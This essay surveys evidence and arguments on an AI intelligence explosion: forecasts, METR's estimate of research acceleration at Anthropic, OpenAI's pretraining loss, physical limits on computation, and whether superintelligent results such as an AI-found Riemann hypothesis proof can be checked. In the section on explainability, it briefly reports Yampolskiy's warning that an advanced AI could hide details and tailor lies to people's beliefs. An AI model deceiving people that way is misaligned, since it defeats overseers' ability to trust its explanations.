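They guessed there was about a 60% chance of an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten years. A "year" here means a year of progress at recent rates from better software and more compute together, which Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind put at roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase and ten years a ten-billionfold one.

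These percentages are judgments about very uncertain inputs, and no one has seen a fully automated loop that could test them. Still, people who think an explosion is likely consider it most plausible that a few years of progress would arrive early. Their less likely case is far more extreme, with ten billion times the effective compute, but effective compute does not measure intelligence, so we can't tell from that figure how intelligent such a system would be.

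### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on an actual company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

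METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends on the choice of models and method, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
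| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

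"Twice as fast" makes sense on an index like this even though "twice as intelligent" does not, because the choice of zero point affects the ratio between two scores but not how fast scores rise. Comparing speeds does require equal steps on the scale. If a point is easier to gain at the top of the index than in the middle, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the index.

Much of the result also rests on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument harder to defend. The result surprised some specialists, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

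*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

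Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

Anthropic's own statements were close to METR's result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those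 models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A doubled pace falls well short of the usual definitions of an explosion, which involve years of progress in months. It is also weak evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself, because a company that adopts a good new tool may double its pace once and then speed up no further. To show a self-sustaining loop, METR would need to see the pace keep rising because the models keep improving, and to separate this from the growth of Anthropic's compute and staff. One comparison between two periods can't do that, but it does show that AI help has become large enough to matter, which earlier estimates of r had to assume.

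### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training better predictors, and proposes average pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI companies. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gave the word that came next a 50% chance, its loss on that word is 0.69, and if it gave the word a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11. Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale.

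OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on code from the company's own files that it had not been trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before then and about 14% a year afterwards.

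Some of the contrast comes from how little the loss changed before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The company's models improved greatly in that time, but nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and during the period it changed how its models divide text into pieces.

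The steep improvement could also be explained without AI researchers. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to gw, fixing the problem in about March 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had not been able to use before. Catching up in this way would produce a steep improvement even if OpenAI's researchers were working no faster than they used to. The commenter doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

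Other measures have not changed so sharply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when two indexes of capability did not. It gives METR's tentative explanation, which is that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

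A loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that intelligence is growing seven times as fast. The curve also can't show whether the loop is sustaining itself, because it doesn't record how much research went into each model or whether people or AI did it. AI could never become infinitely good on this measure, because no one can predict every word that a programmer will type, and so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero.

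### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. His estimate would correspond to a value of 0.1 to 0.2 for Burtsev's reproduction number, which has to be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Each improvement in AI would then lead to another a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on, and the whole series would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

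Naam wrote before METR's assessment, Tadepalli's simulation and OpenAI's loss data. If AI help has raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level, the same arithmetic gives a reproduction number of about 0.42. METR's lower estimate, which includes every developer's models, gives about 0.24. These conversions are crude, because some of the help may be a one-time benefit from new tools. But they suggest that the loop was stronger by November than Naam had thought, though still less than half as strong as it would need to be. Naam's estimate may therefore have been too low, but his conclusion may still hold for now. If AI keeps taking over more of the research, the reproduction number will rise.

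In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that an intelligence explosion in the strong sense is an extraordinary claim, and that its supporters need strong evidence for it. Such an explosion requires AI to improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that we should instead expect growth to slow, because ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

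His evidence on ideas includes computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Despite these diminishing returns, r was around 5, because research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. That would have been more than enough for an explosion if the transistors could have done the research. It is less clear whether r is above the threshold of 1 for AI software, as Tadepalli's interval shows.

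The argument about linear gains depends on the scale, since a steady gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Bottlenecks are a better objection, because the estimates of r ignore most of them. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, but AI has yet to do that. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is still reasonable for the most extreme claims. METR has measured one doubling in pace, and an AI millions of times better than people at anything would be a very long extrapolation from that. Three years of progress in one year is a much smaller claim and needs less evidence.

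Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked on estimates of AI progress, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Both forecasts appear in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026. Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had cited METR's assessment as one reason he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

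METR's assessment had been public for three weeks when Erdil's forecast appeared, so the two men differ more over what to infer from the early signs of a speed-up than over whether those signs exist. Erdil's 20% is also compatible with Tadepalli's 49%, because Erdil's forecast requires the loop to start and carry AI past every human expert within about two years. Tadepalli's has no deadline and includes any loop that would keep accelerating, however gently.

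## What limits even the best possible reasoner

How far an intelligence explosion could go depends on what stops it. Ord lists six ceilings that AI might run into:

1. The limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things, would lose some games and could not predict some events.
2. The limits of resources. The best possible algorithms on the best possible hardware would still have only so much matter and energy to work with.
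3. The limits of the hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. The limits of the algorithms. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program that uses the same compute.
5. The limits of the training data. Much of what people know is hard to put into words, or depends on a setting that no one has recorded.
6. An earlier stall. Some weakness in the AI that starts the process may stop it before any of the other limits matter.

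Only the first of these applies to every possible reasoner. A new kind of chip or AI could lift the third or fourth. An explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions that began with different systems could stop at different levels. Ord complains that people often assume an explosion would end only at those limits, and so picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

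Even the best possible reasoner can't win some games against an opponent who plays correctly. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the game starts with two equal heaps, the second player can always win by copying each move in the other heap, so a six-year-old who knew this strategy would beat any superintelligence that had to go first.

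### How much a kilogram of matter can compute

Resources are the easiest of these limits to put numbers on. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a room-temperature computer with the same power supply could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

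Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how much computing it would take to match the brain at its tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would be enough, given the right software. His calculation from the way neurons signal to each other ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. If each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow a 20-watt computer about 7 × 10^18 operations a second, or 7,000 times the 10^15 estimate.

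Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) derives a limit that applies to reversible steps too. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that minimum is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc², one kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then gets less energy.

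No one is likely to build this computer. All of its mass would have to become energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun puts out. Lloyd also gives a less extreme figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus.

| Computer | Operations per second | Multiple of Carlsmith's brain estimate |
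|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 | 1 |
| 20 watts at Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits erased per operation | 7 × 10^18 | 7,000 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5 × 10^35 |

These comparisons are rough. Lloyd counts simple logical steps, and one arithmetic operation can take thousands of them, so counting arithmetic operations instead would remove three or four zeros from the last two multiples. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, a later paper, lowers the bottom row by a factor of between a thousand and a billion, but lowers the row for ordinary matter only about tenfold. The limit is still many orders of magnitude above the brain. Going from 10^15 to 10^40 operations a second takes 83 doublings, which would take 166 years at one doubling every two years, or seven years at one a month.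 An explosion could therefore go on for a long time before reaching this limit.

Eventually, a larger computer would need more matter. Ord notes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Doubling the time gives at most eight times as many stars, and in the long run this growth is much slower than exponential growth.

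### Problems where speed buys little

All this computing power would make little difference to some problems. Suppose a removal firm has 46 boxes, weighed to many decimal places, and wants to know whether some combination of them has a particular total weight. Each box is either in or out, so there are 2^46 combinations, or about 70 trillion. A computer that checks a billion a second needs about 20 hours to check them all. Adding one more box doubles the time to about 40 hours.

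A computer a billion times as fast could handle 76 boxes in the same 20 hours. That is only 30 more, because each added box doubles the work, and 30 doublings multiply it by about a billion. Even going from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain to Lloyd's exploding laptop would add only 119 boxes.

A better method can help more than a faster computer. In the 1970s computer scientists found they could split the boxes into two groups and look for a partial load from each, so that the two loads add up to the right total. With this method, the original computer can handle roughly 90 boxes in the same time, more than a computer a billion times faster could handle with the old method. But each extra pair of boxes still doubles the work, and for some problems no method can avoid this kind of growth. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that for chess on larger and larger boards, the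 time needed to find perfect moves must grow exponentially.

Most practical problems don't need a perfect answer. The removal firm would be happy with a van that was 99% full, and a rough search finds such a load in moments. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns that is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Timetables and computer chip layouts don't need to be perfect either. Chess programs can't search to the end of the game, yet they easily beat the best human players.

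Approximation doesn't help when an almost correct answer is useless. A decryption key with one wrong digit, for example, produces gibberish, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try. Unless the cipher has a flaw, a superintelligence would have to search through the keys like anyone else. Limits on computation therefore rule out perfection at many tasks, but a superintelligence could still be much better than people at most of them.

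### What thinking cannot find out

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements keep doubling until the forecast is useless. Suppose the errors double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they reach 32 times their original size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is good for ten days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Making the measurements a billion times as accurate adds about 60 days, for a total of about 70.

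The real atmosphere is harder to predict because small errors in it grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. Better reasoning reduces the starting error only if it leads to better instruments. But people often don't need the forecast. A roof in London keeps the rain out even though no one can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year.

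Other questions need an experiment. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows from economics the idea of marginal return, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and lists what else might limit progress: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, chaos, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps in building a bigger accelerator sooner.

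Biology also depends heavily on experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics to the need for laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes tests of small proteins that the company's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five human proteins. The laboratory tested 322 designs and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9% (Faisal, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 2026). Specialised biology tools still did some key steps.

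The laboratory had to test the designs to find the 35 that worked. It tested about nine for each success, so a perfect designer could have cut the number of tests to about a ninth. That would have saved money but perhaps no time, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once in about the time it takes to test one. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, and the human trials that follow take years.

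Luuk (2026) studies this limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* by simulating agents that choose which hypotheses to test. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the most productive hypothesis. An agent that always picks it can be at most ten times as fast as one that identifies it a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might compared with a digital one, the agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4 to make all the available discoveries.

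The result assumes that intelligence affects which test an agent runs but never how long the test takes. Amodei expects AI to change the tests too, such as by replacing some experiments on live animals with experiments on cells. He also thinks a lack of insight holds back some discoveries more than a lack of data does. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. He estimates that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

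Slow experiments hold back AI research less than biology, because most AI tests run on computers. An AI could improve quickly and still have to wait years to find out whether its cancer drug worked. Amodei applies diminishing returns to self-improvement, and concludes in a footnote that self-improvement will have a smaller effect than people might imagine. A critic quoted in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replies that this gives no reason for AI to stop at about the level of the best people. The critic has a point, because marginal returns measure how much extra intelligence achieves, and an AI could keep getting more intelligent while achieving little more at a particular task.

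### More speed or more intelligence

A faster computer may only do the same thinking sooner. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion by imagining a society of simulated people inside a computer and asking what they and the people outside would notice as the computer sped up.

If the simulated people and their surroundings speed up equally, neither they nor the people outside would see intelligence explode. The simulated people would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down, because their own clocks, conversations and thoughts would all speed up together. The people outside would see a society that moves too fast to follow. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter argues that it may eventually look like random noise to them, because data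 compressed as far as possible has no visible pattern.

The point about noise is weaker than it sounds. A compressed file looks random only to someone without the program that unpacks it, and the simulated people could send out a summary in plain English. Hutter accepts that this is possible, but he thinks the human brain's limited capacity would soon end the conversation.

Speeding up only the reasoner lets it put more thought into each decision, but it also has to wait longer, by its own clock, for new information. To a biologist who thought a million times faster than normal, growing cells for a week would feel like 19,000 years. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, however long they think.

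Intelligence depends on more than speed. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and a dog that thought a million times faster would presumably still not discover algebra. He doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. If they are, they could follow a recording of a superintelligence by slowing it down. In *Hutter on Singularity*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson interprets Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a person, as opposed to faster, but confident that there is a lot of room for improvement overall.

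Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with fixed compute, even if algorithms improved. He gave no estimate, and later evidence is more mixed. Tadepalli's simulation, which holds compute fixed, produced an explosion about half the time.

### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the AI library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He said intelligence belongs to a whole system that includes a brain, a body, a culture and a set of problems, so improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He pointed out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He also argued that science already improves itself, since each generation builds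 better tools for the next, but its progress has been roughly linear.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's point-by-point answer to Chollet, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, in 2017. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any patterns, and that our world has many.

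He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. After ten heads in a row, this is 11/12. The rule works for any bias, even if the bias isn't known in advance. On a fair coin, neither the rule nor any other method can do better than 50%. But the rule fails on a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, a pattern a person would soon notice. A person is therefore a more general reasoner than the rule, and something else could be more general than a person.

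Yudkowsky argued that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between exceptional people and others show little about what another design could do. By Chollet's reasoning, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would show that no human could reach the Moon. This is a good reply to Chollet's argument from IQ, but it doesn't establish how far another design could surpass people.

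Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human play in three days, after 4.9 million games against itself. It needed a great deal of experience and could get it quickly because a short program can simulate Go exactly. No one has an equally exact simulation of the human body, which is why OpenAI's protein designs needed laboratory testing. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view on problems that can be simulated accurately, but Chollet's point still holds for other problems.

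Another of Chollet's observations, made in 2017, was that AI systems were specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go. That is now out of date, since a general-purpose model designed the proteins.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the work consists of waiting for things that intelligence can't speed up. In its reply, MIRI suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster than normal, AI might progress only 50 times faster. This would happen if about 2% of the original work consisted of waiting. If half of it did, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. Chollet went further, claiming that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. METR's finding that AI assistance had probably sped up Anthropic's research is evidence against this.

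### Bounded does not mean small

Each of these limits is real, but superintelligence could still be worth worrying about. The speed of light and the impossibility of perfect chess don't imply that AI will stay close to the human level. Yudkowsky fairly compares superintelligence to a supernova, which is dangerously hot even though it isn't infinitely hot.

The comparison with a supernova, which is extremely but not infinitely hot, can't show that AI will far exceed human intelligence. A candle flame isn't infinitely hot either, and astronomers know that a supernova is hotter because they have measured the light from exploding stars. How far AI could surpass people has to be measured one task at a time. There is no room for improvement at tic-tac-toe or at predicting a fair coin, where people already do as well as possible. There was a great deal at chess, where programs overtook the world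 champion and kept improving for decades. No one knows how much room there is in work such as governing a country, where people don't agree on what the best possible performance would be.

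## Whether people could understand a superintelligence

A machine could be much better than people at nearly everything and still explain its work to them. Whether a superintelligence would be incomprehensible depends on what "incomprehensible" means, and people use the word for at least five claims. In the table, "people" means the best experts working together, with computers and plenty of time.

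| Claim | What people could not do | Case where this is true but the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Tell in advance what it will do | The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them. |
| Opaque | Explain how it works inside | No one can fully explain how people recognise faces, but it is easy to check whether someone has named the right person. |
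| Uncheckable | Tell whether its results are correct | A statement about what Julius Caesar ate on the morning he died would be easy to understand, though no one could check it. |
| Unteachable | Learn its results, even with help | A proof could be too long to read in a lifetime but use only familiar ideas. |
| Closed | Form the concepts it uses, however long they tried | There is no further claim. |

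Writers often support the claim that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible with examples that show only that it would be unpredictable. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, writes of systems beyond human comprehension, but also compares humanity to someone playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. That player can't know in advance how Kasparov will win, but can study the game afterwards and see what went wrong.

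### Predicting the outcome but not the moves

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did much to spread the idea that no one can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of how he arrived at the idea. He had tried to write a story about a being with enhanced intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write such a character convincingly, an author would have to think of the character's ideas.

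In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied this to forecasting. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He ended with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who defined God as a mind that has outgrown human understanding. Yet Vinge still predicted that, after the singularity, superhuman minds would communicate much faster than speech allows, would copy and merge parts of themselves, and would not be humanity's tools.

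Others thought people could predict even more. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two replies to Vinge. Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light and thought its values would depend on who built it. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how a person can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess either one's next move would choose the best move they could find, so their guess would be the same for both. They would still expect Kasparov to win. In another example, Yudkowsky is in an unfamiliar city and a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn but is confident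 that they will arrive.

This confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get Yudkowsky to the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. We know what Kasparov wants because the rules of chess define winning. But developers may not know what goals an AI has learned in training. If they don't, they can infer from its greater ability only that it will probably get what it wants, and they can't predict the outcome as Yudkowsky predicts his arrival.

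LessWrong's article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program that chooses its moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. The random program then chooses each of the same moves with a 5% chance. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. A surprising move is probably good if Deep Blue made it, and probably a blunder if the random program did.

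Yampolskiy offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can predict its decisions.

The proof shows at most that no one can work out all of the decisions unaided. Someone who ran an exact copy of a chess program could know its next move without being able to play chess, and anyone can predict some moves in tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability is different from incomprehensibility. Unpredictability isn't a reliable sign of intelligence either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI might be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to explore.

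### Explaining how it works

A second paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), argues that people could never fully explain some of an advanced AI's decisions. Its example is a neural network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An exact explanation would list all 100 facts and every number in the network, which wouldn't help anyone understand the decision. A short explanation might mention only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them. Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

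He supports this with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. So no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code, and the same is true at any length. If a useful explanation is a compressed version of the decision, some decisions will have no useful explanation.

The result guarantees that some strings can't be compressed, but it doesn't show whether any real decision is like that. Unlike a string of random digits, a record of something with regular patterns can usually be compressed. Neural networks work because they find patterns in their data, so we should expect that at least part of what they do can be compressed.

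Complete accuracy is also a very high standard. Engineers explain why a bridge stands up without accounting for every atom. An explanation can be both short and exact if it answers a narrower question. The bank could tell an applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher, and could check this by rerunning the network with the new figure. That leaves out much of how the network works, but it may be what the applicant needs to know.

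Yampolskiy grants that people are black boxes too, since they can't explain how they recognise faces and often invent reasons for their actions afterwards. A system can therefore be opaque with only ordinary human intelligence. Opacity matters more in a system that might be hiding something, because a short explanation could leave out the dangerous details. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could also tailor lies to what people know and believe. People therefore need a way to check an AI's explanation even when they find it clear and convincing.

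### Answers that are easier to check than to find

An answer can be very hard to find but easy to check. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's AI model Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post.

The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For some of these rules, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number for every input, which guarantees that two different inputs give different outputs if they are close enough together. The conjecture was that, for these rules, any two different inputs, however far apart, give different outputs.

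Alpöge's counterexample is a rule for three numbers. Its determinant is always −2, but these three inputs all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone who knows school algebra can check the outputs. For inputs x, y and z, the third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the second set of inputs, this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but is also routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified the example in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using a computer proof dated the same day as the announcement.

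The mathematician Terence Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, explains why the example was so hard to find. The determinant of an arbitrary rule of this size could contain about 1,300 terms that vary with the input, and all of them have to cancel out. The rule's three formulas have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

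Tao's post is dated one day after Alpöge's announcement, and it also gives a geometric explanation that other people had found by then. The rule is a disguised way of multiplying two simpler expressions. For example, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is the product of each of these pairs:

- x − 1 and x² − 5x + 6
- x − 2 and x² − 4x + 3
- x − 3 and x² − 3x + 2

Three different inputs therefore give the same output. But these inputs are far apart, and a small change to the product can't turn one pair into another. If the two expressions in a pair have no root in common, someone who knows roughly what they were can recover them exactly from their product, so nearby inputs always give different outputs.

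The remaining step is to show that the allowed pairs form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation, but calls it a "miracle" for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of the variables appear in the rule, but not the numbers that multiply those combinations. So mathematicians can check the whole counterexample and understand most of how it works.

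The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude and released on November 20, 2026, was a harder test. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the important points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line. If they do, this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer code, but no paper.

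The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. People can trust the result without following the argument, as long as they know that the code states the right theorem and that the checking program works. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

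Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. So within about a day, people could be confident that the proof was correct, though almost no one could say how it worked.

Understanding the proof will take longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, a mathematician would need 34 years to read that many. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years. Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes thought mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

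Some of the difficulty came from the first version of the proof, not from the theorem. On November 25 a 76,000-line proof appeared, less than 1/200 as long as the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Lines of Lean don't convert neatly into pages, but if the written version shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 1,100 pages long, which a specialist could read in a few months.

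Rubinstein has also used three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof for human readers. A 265-page draft dated November 22 derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime numbers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms. It proves none of these statements outright, so readers can see the overall plan of the argument but still have to rely on the Lean code for its central part.

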